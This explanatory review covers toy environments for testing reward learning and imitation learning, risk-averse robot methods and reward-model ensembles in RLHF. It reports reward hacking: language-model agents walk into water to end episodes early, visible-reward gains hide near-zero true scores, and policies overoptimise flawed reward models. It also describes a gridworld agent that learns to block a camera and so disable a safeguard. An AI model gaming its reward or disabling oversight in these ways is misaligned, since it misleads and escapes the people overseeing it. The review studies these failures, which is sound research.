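The RiskyPath task has a safe two-step path to a goal worth 1, and a shortcut that leads with equal probability to the goal or to a state worth −100. It exposes a flaw in maximum entropy IRL, which makes a path's probability proportional to exp(total reward) and so treats the demonstrator as if she could choose the gamble's outcome as well as her action. If rewards accumulate at every step, a shortcut that reaches the goal earns 1 more than the safe path because it gets there one step sooner. The formula therefore makes it e (about 2.7) times as probable as the safe path, even though taking the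 shortcut loses heavily on average.

Maximum entropy IRL did poorly on this task, as expected. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles random transitions correctly and did well. The robot on BROIL's red and white grid never slipped, so the mishandling of random transitions can't explain why maximum entropy IRL did poorly there.

Two other tasks show how much depends on the kind of human data:

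- In InitShift, two left-or-right choices lead to one of four end points. The demonstrator always goes right twice and reaches the best one. The learner starts one step down on the left, where going left earns +1 and going right earns −1, and no demonstration covers this choice. Methods that rewarded actions did worse than random because they had learned that going right is good. A method that learned from preferences succeeded, since it could compare runs from the learner's own starting point.
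- In Branching, the agent has to make ten correct two-way choices in a row, which a random agent manages once in 1,024 attempts. Imitators could copy the demonstrator's path. The preference method did worse because it had to find the goal by itself before any comparison could favour it.

Freire and colleagues used the tasks to improve the preference method. The most stable version made 10% of its moves at random while collecting runs for comparison, and its returns were similar to or much better than the original's. Adding a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour improved results on Branching but worsened them on two tasks with many possible states.

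Each score is an average over 15 random seeds, but the algorithms mostly ran with default settings, so better tuning could change their ranking. The demonstrators were optimal and the preferences followed the true reward, so the tests contain no human error.

### When the length of an episode reveals the goal

DERAIL also compared three implementations of GAIL on a pair of tasks called EarlyTerm. In both, the agent can alternate between two states for ten steps or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step is worth +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two implementations matched the expert on the +1 task and did worse than random on the −1 task. The third did the reverse. Either task alone would have made at least one implementation appear to have learned the reward.

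Their behaviour came from the sign of the learned reward. Suppose GAIL's discriminator has learned nothing, so its output f is 0.5 everywhere. With −log f as the reward, each step earns about 0.69, so ten steps earn 6.9 and stopping after two earns 1.4. With log(1 − f), each step earns about −0.69, so the robot does best by stopping as soon as it can. This happens because the programs assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) traces the bias to this implicit zero and to the form of the reward, and points out that a reward that is always negative can't represent a bonus for survival.

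A poor reward learner can look good on a standard benchmark. In many walking tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over, so a robot that receives the same positive reward at every step will learn to stay upright. It may score well without having learned anything from the demonstrations. The engineers chose the ending rule with the goal in mind, so it gives the learner information about the goal.

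*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* removes the bias by learning a separate reward for the time after an episode ends. Stopping early then gives the same total reward as continuing if the discriminator has learned nothing. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that this method requires extra terminal states and turns a finite task into an infinite one.

A simpler remedy is to give all episodes of a task the same length, as MAGICAL does. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes replacing early endings in robot tasks with penalties that the agent had to learn about from feedback. In Atari games, the researchers also stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended.

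The seals suite, which Gleave, Freire and two colleagues released in 2020, makes such changes available as ready-made environments. HumanCompatibleAI's *seals User Guide* divides the tasks into diagnostic ones like DERAIL's and "renovated" versions of standard benchmarks. The renovated tasks hide clues such as episode boundaries and on-screen scores, and they let the agent observe everything needed to calculate the reward. If the score in an Atari game were visible, a program could learn to read it instead of learning which kind of play people prefer.

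In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward. The seals version changes the task so that the episode continues after the robot falls and the robot's position is always visible. A robot with a constant reward then earns the same total whether it hops or lies on the ground, so it has no incentive to stay up. *imitation* (2022), which describes a library of imitation learning programs, uses Hopper and four other seals tasks as benchmarks.

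Real robots have to stop when they fall, and an engineer can reasonably use that information. Using it is a problem in a benchmark when the resulting behaviour is credited to reward learning.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

The user guide describes seals as under active development, but the software index ecosyste.ms lists its last code change as September 2023. The most recent entries in HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases* include score masking for seven Atari games, support for the newer Gymnasium interface and a small bug fix. The seals code also includes DERAIL's tasks. It is less clear whether researchers still use MAGICAL.

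More recent papers have used AI Safety Gridworlds. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) includes environments labelled Safety-Gridworlds in its experiments, and two papers from 2026 used the grids to test language models.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) presented the grids as text and told the models which moves were available but not what the goal was. On the lava world, where a good score is about 40, GPT-5-mini averaged −34.1, Qwen3-235B-Instruct −54.7 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking −6.5. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2017 because episodes ended after 50 steps instead of 100. The models also had no training on the original layout, so the moved bridge can't explain their low scores. In one failed run, GPT-5-mini got its position wrong and moved up into the lava, which suggests it had trouble reading the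 map.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Training worked well on the lava world. In the boat race, it raised the visible reward of the two largest models to about 22, but their hidden score ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. On the island, most of the models learned to walk into the surrounding water because ending the episode early avoided the penalty for further steps.

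In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) warned Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash whenever an action was unsafe according to the hidden score or a related rule. After every three episodes, each model wrote itself rules for the next round. In the final round, Claude's median number of warnings was zero on all five grids tested, which did not include the lava world. This use of the hidden score comes close to what Leike and colleagues excluded. Gallego argues that a human reviewer could often flag a dangerous action without being able to explain the danger or write a rule.

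He also reports that reflecting on the visible reward alone makes models less safe, but his results are mixed. In the boat race, such reflection lowered Claude's median hidden score from 20 to −10. The visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the model had planned badly instead of exploiting the reward. On another grid, where a drink makes the agent's later moves mostly random, the same reflection raised the hidden score from −4 to 44.

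No single suite has replaced these. Gallego also wrote text versions of the same safety problems, set in office tasks such as moving a database. For agents that move continuously, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists Safety Gym, where simulated robots drive to a goal while avoiding unsafe areas. Many imitation learning researchers still use general reinforcement learning benchmarks. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) lists classic control tasks, MuJoCo robots and Atari games among the environments used for validation. Unless researchers modify them, these benchmarks usually test an imitator in the same setting as its demonstrations, the practice MAGICAL was meant to change.

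## From toy tasks to robots and language models

PG-BROIL's largest test was the Atari game Boxing, where the learner had to find only three reward weights. Researchers have tried related ideas on simulated vehicles, arms and drones, on a few physical robots, and on language models. Each study keeps part of the toy version and changes the rest, most often the kind of uncertainty. The uncertainty may be about how bad a surface is, as on the red and white grid, or about how the robot's own body will move.

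### A ground robot that had never seen mud

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) moved Lavaland's problem into a simulated 3D village with grass, asphalt and mud. A person drove a simulated off-road vehicle by remote control through an area without mud, keeping almost entirely to the asphalt. The robot then had to reach goals in areas with mud.

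The method keeps the posterior over rewards but infers it from demonstrations instead of the designer's proxy reward. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of three terrain features. Each weight can be −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions, few enough to calculate the probability of each. At the end of training, the method settles on one weight per terrain rather than planning over all 64 candidates, and an ordinary route planner searches for the best path under those weights. Ellis and colleagues chose this design because planning with a single reward function takes less computation while the robot is moving.

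The caution comes from how the method picks the weight for each terrain. It calculates the entropy of the weight's probabilities, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means all four values are equally likely. If the entropy reaches a threshold, the method plans for the worst case by using the lowest possible weight, −2. Otherwise it uses the average.

Ellis and colleagues compared maximum entropy IRL with two versions of their method, one starting from a uniform prior and the other from an informed prior, which has a preference between terrains built in. The figures for mud and path length are averages over five runs.

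| Measure | Uniform prior | Informed prior | Maximum entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of grass | −0.26 | −0.69 | −0.30 |
| Weight of mud | −0.69 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Weight of asphalt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Time in mud, scenario 1 | 21% | 6% | 31% |
| Time in mud, scenario 2 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Time in mud, scenario 3 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Path length, scenario 1 | 336 | 343 | 327 |
| Path length, scenario 2 | 436 | 431 | 267 |
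| Path length, scenario 3 | 455 | 493 | 465 |

Maximum entropy IRL left the weight of mud at its starting value of zero because the demonstrations never touched mud. Grass had a negative weight, so the robot preferred mud to grass. Both versions of the new method avoided mud completely in two of the three scenarios. In the second scenario, this made the path more than 60% longer. In the third, the uniform-prior robot took a slightly shorter path than the robot that drove through mud.

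However, the worst-case rule was never used. Ellis and colleagues set its entropy threshold at 0.99, and the highest entropy was 0.981, so every weight in the table is an average. Mud's low weight is largely due to the list of allowed values, which average −0.5. If the list had run from −1 to 2, a terrain the robot knew nothing about would have started at +0.5. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule would have applied to both grass and mud in the uniform-prior version and given each a weight of −2. The robot would then have had no preference between a surface the driver avoided and one she had never seen. The experiment is good evidence that a default weight of zero is dangerous, but it doesn't test the worst-case rule.

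The simulator also supplied correct terrain labels, including one for mud, and the robot mapped each area before planning. The harder versions of Lavaland left out the label for the unfamiliar terrain. Ellis and colleagues suggest learning features from raw sensor data as future work.

### An arm that has to be careful about chance

In most of the newer robot studies, the reward is known and the uncertainty is about movement. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Toyota robot with an arm on a wheeled base. In one task it had to reach a point in a room while an obstacle moved at random, and in a second it had to pick up a cube from a table.

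Training has two stages. A teacher program first learns by trial and error, using exact measurements of its surroundings that a real robot wouldn't have. Its critic predicts 200 values that describe the whole range of possible returns instead of one average. A weighting rule then makes bad returns count for more when the teacher updates its policy. With the Wang rule, the weight of the worst share τ of returns is

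g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + β),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β sets the caution. At β = 0 the worst 5% of returns have 5% of the weight, and at β = 1 they have about 26%. An operator can change β while the robot is running.

In the second stage, a student program that uses depth-camera images learns to copy the teacher. The student controls the robot for most of this stage, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each state. This gives the student examples for the states its own mistakes lead to, which behavioural cloning does not provide. The policy acts 30 times a second, so a person could hardly take the teacher's place.

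Groom and colleagues give extra weight to bad results, as in the toy tasks. But their tail of bad results consists of chance outcomes under one handwritten reward function, whereas BROIL's consists of candidate reward functions. They acknowledge that they treat all uncertainty as chance.

The students that could adjust their caution performed about as well overall as those trained without caution. The effect of caution was harder to see than on a gridworld, where it is visible as a detour around a cell. Both tasks add up many reward terms, such as those for reaching the goal, moving smoothly and avoiding collisions. According to Groom and colleagues, cautious behaviour can often "remain hidden beneath competing reward signals". The success rates alone could therefore suggest that β did very little.

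They therefore studied one difficult arrangement, with the cube near the limit of the arm's reach, and averaged the worst 20% of 800 runs. Cautious settings did better on this measure. This is the clearest evidence of caution, but it comes from a single arrangement. Risk-seeking settings had a higher average return but varied more, because the robot tried to grasp the cube sooner. A quick grasp leaves more time to collect reward at the goal but is sometimes poor.

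Groom and colleagues could not train a plain CVaR policy on the cube task, although a standard algorithm without a risk measure failed there too. In the navigation task, behaviour became much worse when the CVaR covered less than the worst 5%. They suspect noise in the critic's predictions. With 200 predicted values, the worst 5% contains ten and the worst 1% only two, so a few inaccurate predictions can determine what the robot tries to avoid. Similarly, the worst 5% in TrashBot was a single reward function.

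### Drones and disturbances

A robot can also drift away from its demonstrations because its model of its own movement is wrong. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia et al., 2025) combines two remedies. The first is an imitation method that matches both the expert's actions and how those actions change when the state changes slightly. Suppose an expert flies along a line and steers right whenever she is to the left of it. A policy that matches only her actions on the line learns to fly straight, while one that also matches how they change learns to steer back. The second remedy is a controller that compares the robot's predicted and actual movement and cancels the difference.

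Gahlawat and colleagues prove that the total gap between the robot and the expert is at most the gap from copying errors plus the gap from disturbances. Their experiment used an abstract system described by four numbers, with 20 expert trajectories for training and 100 simulated test runs. With disturbances, the imitation policy became unstable on its own but stayed close to the expert when the controller was added.

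*Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) applies the combination to a simulated drone. The drone learns from ten demonstrations in which a planning program flies a horizontal circle of radius 0.8. The permitted area ends at x = 0.8 and y = 0.8, so a circle of that size around the origin touches both edges. A small push where they touch carries the drone into the forbidden area even if it copies the expert perfectly.

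Training therefore adds a penalty based on the CVaR of the distance by which the drone crosses an edge. For straight edges this becomes a simple margin. The drone's next position, calculated without disturbances, must lie at least

ρ / √(δ/n)

inside each edge, where ρ limits how far the disturbances can shift the drone's distribution of positions, δ is the accepted risk and n is the number of edges. With ρ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and two edges, the margin is about 0.063.

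Only the version with this penalty kept the drone out of the forbidden area. The drone left the demonstrated circle near the edges but followed it closely elsewhere. The version with the correcting controller but no penalty stayed closer to the circle than plain imitation did, and still crossed the edge.

This is almost the reverse of the problem in Lavaland, because the engineer tells the drone exactly which area is forbidden. The safety of the plan also depends on ρ, which Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose by experiment because it is difficult to calculate for a policy that is still being learned. Their training method also needs the rate of change of the expert's actions, which a planning program can supply but an ordinary recording of a person doesn't contain.

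More varied recordings can also help with disturbances. In *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, Yoon and Seo (2026) use recordings from weak and even random policies alongside the expert's, and their method learns how much weight to give each recorded action. They tested it by adding noise to the state readings of four simulated bodies. On the two-legged Walker, their method and behavioural cloning both scored 109 without noise, but at the highest noise level their method scored 49 and behavioural cloning scored 1. They attribute much of the gain to wider coverage of the states a robot might reach. The noise didn't change the task's goal, so the test doesn't show what the robot would do with an unfamiliar surface.

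### Learning from collisions, and the only physical robots

The experiment with the lucky demonstrator showed that a danger can go unnoticed when the recordings contain no failures. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, included failures in their data. They recorded 200,000 steps from a trained navigation program in a simulated room, 90% from successful runs and 10% from runs that ended in a collision.

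The method trains a critic on both kinds of recording, so the critic gives low values to actions that tend to end in collisions. The policy copies only the successful runs, weighting each action by exp(A), where A is how much better the critic rates the action than the usual behaviour in that state. An action with A = −1 gets a weight of 0.37, compared with 2.7 for A = 1. A risky move in a run that happened to end well therefore has less influence on the policy.

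The next table shows results in the training room and two new rooms. The middle two methods use the same learning algorithm, implicit Q-learning, without the separation.

| Method | Collisions, training room | Collisions, second room | Collisions, third room | Collisions, overall | Success, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.3% | 3.3% | 30.7% | 13.1% | 82.2% |
| Q-learning, successful runs only | 6.0% | 3.6% | 27.4% | 12.3% | 83.3% |
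| Q-learning, all runs mixed | 7.2% | 4.8% | 32.4% | 14.8% | 80.8% |
| Separated method | 4.7% | 2.7% | 25.3% | 10.9% | 85.3% |

The separated method had the fewest collisions in every room, but the gains were modest. Its overall collision rate was 10.9% (standard deviation 1.6), compared with 12.3% (standard deviation 2.7) for learning from successes alone. In the most difficult room, it collided in a quarter of its attempts. Adding the collision data without separating it made the robot perform worse than learning from successes alone.

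Some of the improvement over training on mixed data could come from using fewer collisions rather than from keeping them away from the policy. Collisions made up 10% of the recorded data but only 1.5% of the data that the separated method's critic used in each update.

Wang and colleagues then ran the policy, without further training, on a wheeled Turtlebot2 in three indoor settings and on a four-legged Unitree Go2 in another. The separated method reached the goals without collisions, while the other methods hit obstacles or got stuck. In one run, the robot avoided a pedestrian who appeared suddenly. These runs are evidence that the policy can work with real sensors and on a different body.

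The physical runs are shown as paths and videos without failure rates, so it is hard to say how reliable the robots were. A robot that collides in a quarter of its attempts would still complete three in a row without a collision 42% of the time. Wang and colleagues wrote the reward by hand, with a bonus for reaching the goal, a penalty for collisions and a small reward for progress. The physical runs therefore involved no uncertainty about the reward, which Ellis and colleagues tested only in simulation.

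### Several reward models in place of a posterior

Uncertainty about the reward is more central to work on language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF usually models preferences with the same formula that Bayesian REX applies to recorded runs.

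*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics involved, points out that a reward model's good fit to the comparisons guarantees little once a program optimises against it. The language model may move towards answers that score well but people judge poorly, such as repetitive, overlong or exaggerated ones. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot failed in a similar way when it moved the spoon behind the person's head.

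On a small grid, a program can sample thousands of reward functions from a posterior. Sampling the weights of a reward model in the same way would take far too much computation, because the model is a large neural network. Researchers instead train several reward models on the same comparisons, each with a different random starting point or a different random sample of the comparisons. They treat each member of this ensemble as an equally likely candidate. The members tend to agree on answers that resemble the training data and can disagree on unfamiliar ones.

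An ensemble is a rough substitute for a posterior, because the share of members that make a given prediction need not match that prediction's probability. Ensembles are also small, often with three to five members. With three members, the worst 5% of scores is just the lowest score.

Suppose three reward models score answer A at 5, 5 and −1, and all three score answer B at 2. The choice depends on how an engineer combines the scores:

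| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 2 | A |
| Lowest score | −1 | 2 | B |
| Average minus half the variance | −1 | 2 | B |
| Entropic, β = 10 | 2.58 | 2 | A |
| Entropic, β = 1 | 0.09 | 2 | B |

The entropic rows use a formula from Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*:

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

They show that the common rules are special or approximate cases of the formula. The result approaches the average score as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks towards zero. For large β, it is roughly the average minus 1/(2β) times the variance, which is the rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance. With a = 1/β, the formula is also the entropic risk measure that Javed and colleagues tried on the gray-zone tasks.

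An engineer could also use the soft-robust objective, which mixes the average score with the lowest. Answer A would then score 3 × lambda − (1 − lambda) and beat answer B only if lambda exceeded 0.75.

### Scoring answers one at a time

BROIL adds up a policy's whole return under each candidate reward before finding the worst candidates. The ensemble rules instead combine the reward models' scores separately for each answer, much like the step-by-step planner in Lavaland. They can therefore reject a style of answering because of low scores on different answers, even if no single reward model gives all of those scores.

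Lavaland's reference-point problem also arises with reward models learned from comparisons. Comparisons depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same number to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change its predictions. But it can change which answer has the highest minimum score across the models, so the engineer has to give the models a common zero point first.

### What the ensembles achieved

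*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used a hidden score, as the toy environments do. A "gold" reward model stood in for the human, and the experiment tracked the gold score while optimising against an ensemble of proxy reward models. Overoptimisation occurs when the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

One test used best-of-n, where a program generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The lowest-score rule and the variance rule showed no overoptimisation, even with thousands of answers per question. The average rule did overoptimise when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. When the language model was trained by reinforcement learning instead, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. The cautious rules always matched or beat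 a single reward model in final performance.

A gold model makes the result measurable, but it is still a neural network. If it scores long answers too highly for the same reason the proxies do, the gold score will not show the error. The true reward in a gridworld does not have this problem because the experimenter defined it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that a language model optimised for one reward model did not necessarily score better under another reward model trained on the same data. Ensembles of reward models helped, both when choosing between finished answers and during training. They helped more when the members had separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns from general text, than when only the later fine-tuning differed. Even then, some kinds of reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors.

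Pretraining each model separately takes a lot of compute, so later work has looked for designs that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one shared network with three output layers and averaged the results over three random seeds. The gold score declined much less than it did with a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other options, including small trainable additions to a shared network, which were more effective against reward hacking than separate output layers in one earlier comparison.

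Bayesian REX reduced computation the same way, by freezing its network and varying only the final weights. The drawback is that if the shared network discards the information that separates a correct answer from a confident wrong one, no output layer can recover it, and the ensemble members will agree on both.

### Why shared errors give no warning

Write the score that reward model i gives an answer as

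rᵢ = u + b + eᵢ,

where u is the answer's true value, b is an error common to all the members and eᵢ is the member's own error. An ensemble measures uncertainty by comparing its members, and the difference between two scores is eᵢ − eⱼ. The shared error b cancels, so the disagreement is the same whether b is zero or enormous. Adding members makes the average of the eᵢ smaller, but it leaves b untouched.

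Suppose people in the training data often preferred longer answers, and all three reward models have learned to reward length. A padded answer with a true value of 1 scores 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9, while a short answer with a true value of 2 scores 2.4, 2.0 and 1.6. The padded answer has the higher average, the higher minimum and the smaller variance, so penalising variance more heavily increases its lead.

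The robot in Lavaland that saw only colours had the same problem, because every candidate it considered rated lava above the target.

Members of an ensemble share errors because they share data, raters and often a base model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment by Gleave and Irving, who trained several language reward models on different samples of the data. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. Asking people about the answers on which the members disagreed most worked no better than asking about random ones. Gleave and Irving think this was partly because the members all started from the same language model. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore poor evidence that a score is right, though disagreement can still be a useful warning.

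### Recent forms of caution, and one that backfired

Newer methods still rely heavily on ensembles. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) builds reward uncertainty into policy training and measures it either with an ensemble or by prompting a language model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reduces the reward when its ensemble disagrees or when human annotators' ratings vary widely. These two kinds of disagreement call for different responses, because more comparisons can settle a disagreement between reward models, but annotators may want different things and continue to disagree.

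Staying close to known behaviour is another common form of caution, but it can backfire. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies language models trained first on stored data and then with new feedback. In its experiments, a stronger pull towards the original model in the first stage could increase reward hacking in the second, when the model moved into unfamiliar territory. This contradicts the usual assumption that such a pull makes the second stage safer. An ensemble of three small reward models supplied both the reward and the measure of uncertainty, so an error common to all three would not have shown up as uncertainty.

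### Avoiding the worst answers

Risk-averse fine-tuning also uses CVaR, but usually to deal with chance. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce good answers and, occasionally, terrible ones. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) takes one existing reward model and trains the language model to improve its worst returns. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) writes this kind of objective as

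maximise E_x [ CVaR_α( G(x, Y) ) ],

where x is a question, Y is a randomly generated answer and G is its reward after a penalty for moving away from the original model. Here α is the share of worst answers, so 0.05 corresponds to 0.95 in BROIL. The objective takes the worst answers to each question and then averages over the questions. Some questions can therefore still have much worse results than others.

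Suppose 95% of a model's answers to a question score 10 and the other 5% are harmful. If the reward model scores the harmful answers −20, they make up the worst 5%, and training pushes the model away from them. If it scores them 10 as well, training can't distinguish them from the other answers, however small α is. Protecting against a faulty reward model too would require several reward models as well as many sampled answers, and a way to combine the worst case over answers with the worst case over reward models.

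### Language models on a grid

Some researchers have also tested language models in toy environments. Çağatan and Zhao, and separately Gallego, kept the maps and hidden scores of AI Safety Gridworlds but used a language model as the learner. Neither study required the model to infer a goal from demonstrations or to plan across several candidate rewards, so they offer little evidence about the kind of caution that BROIL provides.

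An experiment closer to the red and white grid would give a language model a few recorded paths, then start it where the shortest way out crosses a terrain that those paths avoid. The terrain would need a neutral name. A language model already associates lava with danger from its training text, so it could avoid a cell labeled "lava" without learning anything from the demonstrations.

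## What a result in a toy environment can and cannot establish

The table compares the environments by what the learner did not know, what the experimenters changed before the test, what they measured and what they supplied.

| Environment | Unknown to the learner | Change in the test | Measure | Supplied by the experimenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavaland | Reward of lava | Lava appears | Share of runs that enter lava | Exact training map, planner and, in two of four versions, a lava feature |
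| Red and white grid | Costs of both colours | New starting cells on the same map | Average return and CVaR over sampled rewards | Colour features, exact transition probabilities |
| Point mass with gray zones | Reward of the zone | None | Average return and CVaR | Five candidate rewards with their probabilities |
| TrashBot | Weights of three features | New positions for the trash | Pieces collected, steps in the gray area | The three features, three comparisons |
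| Second Reacher task | Weight of the red region | Region sometimes blocks the way to the goal | Steps in the region and at the target | A feature that marks the region |
| Lucky demonstrator | Whether a risky move will fail | Failures can now happen | Distance from the demonstrator's visits | A simulator that includes the failures |
| Maze with a moved wall | The demonstrator's reward | Wall on the other side | Success in reaching the goal | Retraining in the changed maze |
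| CoinRun | Nothing about the reward, but two goals fit it | Coin in a random place | How often the agent ignores the coin | True reward throughout training |
| Lava world | Where the bridge will be | Bridge moves by one cell | Return on the changed map | The whole map as numbers |
| MAGICAL | The goal of the task | New layouts, colours and shapes | Score from 0 to 1 | Ten human demonstrations per task |
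| Village with mud | Cost of mud | Mud appears | Time in mud, path length | Correct terrain labels, 64 candidate rewards |
| Reward model ensembles | True quality of an answer | Answers unlike the training data | Score from a "gold" model | Several reward models |

Most of the tasks with an unknown surface gave the method a feature, a label or a list of candidate rewards that singled out that surface, so the method only had to assign the surface a value. A real robot would first have to detect that the surface was new, and only the harder versions of Lavaland tested this.

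### What one small case can prove

A single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, even if it is very small. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) points to Baird's counterexample, a classic problem with only seven states. It shows that temporal difference learning, a standard way of estimating future reward, can diverge when it learns from behaviour other than its own, so the method is not reliable in general.

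Several of the imitation experiments are also counterexamples to general claims. The maze with the moved wall shows that a reward function can explain the demonstrations and still fail on a changed map. In Tien and colleagues' feeding robot experiment, a reward model was unsafe to optimise despite 97.6% accuracy on new comparisons.

A toy environment can also show that a mechanism is possible. *AI Risk Demos* describes a 5 by 7 grid where a camera ends the run after the agent pushes one block into a hole. After perhaps 100,000 trials, a simple learning program learned to put a block in front of the camera and then push several others into the hole. The program had no model of the camera and did no planning, which shows that an agent can disable a safeguard without either.

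Philosophers of science distinguish explaining how something could happen from explaining how it did happen. Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model explains how segregation could happen. Households of two groups move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and the board can become sharply divided even though every household would accept a mixed neighbourhood. The model establishes that mild preferences can be enough to produce segregation, but explaining why a particular city is segregated would require evidence about that city, including its laws and housing market. Similarly, the example of the block and the camera doesn't show that any working robot has disabled a safeguard for this reason.

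Small tasks also help isolate a cause, because the experimenter can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. In one of the AI Safety Gridworlds, the agent can drink whisky for 5 points on its way to a reward of 50, but 90% of its later moves are random. Leike and colleagues trained the Rainbow algorithm on this grid with two update rules, and the choice of rule determined whether the agent drank. With Q-learning, which values an action as if the agent will behave perfectly afterwards, it drank the whisky. With Sarsa, which values an action according to how the agent really behaves, it walked around the flask.

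Even a clean comparison does not always show why a change helped. On TrashBot, for instance, some of the gain from giving weight to the worst cases may have been luck.

### Carrying an explanation to a larger system

Patterson and colleagues argue that an explanation of why an algorithm behaves as it does tends to generalise, while the algorithm's ranking on a few environments does not. They compare algorithm research with structural engineering, and quote Hooker's remark that it would be absurd to base that field only on competitions between complete bridges. Engineers also need controlled tests of materials. The breaking strength of a steel sample is useful, even though the sample looks nothing like a bridge, because engineers know which parts of a bridge carry a similar load.

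An explanation of a failure in a toy environment has to name conditions that someone can check in other systems. Researchers attribute the failure in Baird's counterexample, and others like it, to three conditions occurring together. The algorithm builds its estimates on other estimates, learns from behaviour other than its own, and uses an approximate formula instead of a separate entry for each state. An engineer can check for all three in a large system, even if it looks nothing like Baird's seven-state problem.

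An engineer can also look for the conditions under which a robot can misread its goal. The human's data must fit several reward functions, those functions must assign different rewards to something the robot will encounter, and the difference must affect the robot's choice. Lavaland meets all three conditions. A delivery robot may not meet them if its recordings show people choosing among all the surfaces on its route, and the Lavaland result would then be largely irrelevant to it. The result would become relevant again if the company added a route across an unfamiliar footbridge.

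### When failing a simple test is bad news

Leike and colleagues suggest that their grids could serve as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely there is "also unlikely to behave safely in real-world, safety-critical environments". This is plausible, but the inference is weaker if methods that would be safe in real use often fail the grids.

Suppose 20% of the candidate methods would be safe in real use. Safe methods pass the grid test 95% of the time, and unsafe ones pass 60% of the time. If a method fails, the probability that it is safe drops from 20% to 3%. Now suppose the grid lacks something that safe methods need, so they also pass only 60% of the time. The probability then stays at 20% whether a method passes or fails.

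A failure in a toy environment is most likely to recur in larger tasks when it comes from the method's own assumptions. Maximum entropy IRL favoured the losing gamble in RiskyPath because its formula treats chance outcomes as choices, and the formula would do the same in a larger task with random events. A robot that assumes reward is a linear function of red, green and blue will misjudge lava on any map with the same colours and rewards. More data wouldn't correct this, because the designer excluded the right reward function from those the robot can learn.

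A toy result supports a much weaker claim when the test leaves out data the method would normally have. In the lava world, each agent trained on a single layout, so the poor scores show only that the algorithms generalise badly from one layout. A company could train the same algorithms on thousands of layouts before using them.

Toy experiments can also leave out prior knowledge. The robots that failed MAGICAL's FixColour task had started from scratch, so their failure is weak evidence about a robot that has already learned how people usually sort objects. Presenting a grid as text can also add a difficulty that the real task doesn't have. GPT-5-mini, for example, lost track of its position and moved into the lava.

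Some algorithms do well on large tasks and badly on small ones, although the examples here concern performance rather than safety. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites evidence that leading systems can't solve simple toy tasks without extensive re-engineering. Patterson and colleagues give the example of Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. An older algorithm with a simple representation learns a good policy in about a dozen attempts. DQN, which became known for playing Atari games, learns more slowly and settles on a worse policy. Leike and colleagues also had to tune their algorithms considerably to get them to collect the visible reward on the grids, because random moves explore the grids inefficiently.

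After a failure in a toy environment, researchers should rerun the test with what the method would have in real use, such as many layouts, ordinary prior knowledge and careful tuning. If the agent still fails, there is a much stronger case for expecting trouble elsewhere.

### Why passing is weaker evidence

In the first version of the example above, passing the grid raises the probability that a method is safe from 20% to only 28%. Most unsafe methods also pass, because a small map contains few of the ways a real system can go wrong. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove there isn't one.

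A robot with a perfect test record may also still fail occasionally. If it completes 100 independent test runs without entering lava, its true failure rate could still be almost 3%, since a robot with that rate would complete all 100 runs safely about 5% of the time. At that rate, a delivery robot that makes 1,000 trips a year would fail on about 30 of them, even if the environment stayed the same as in testing.

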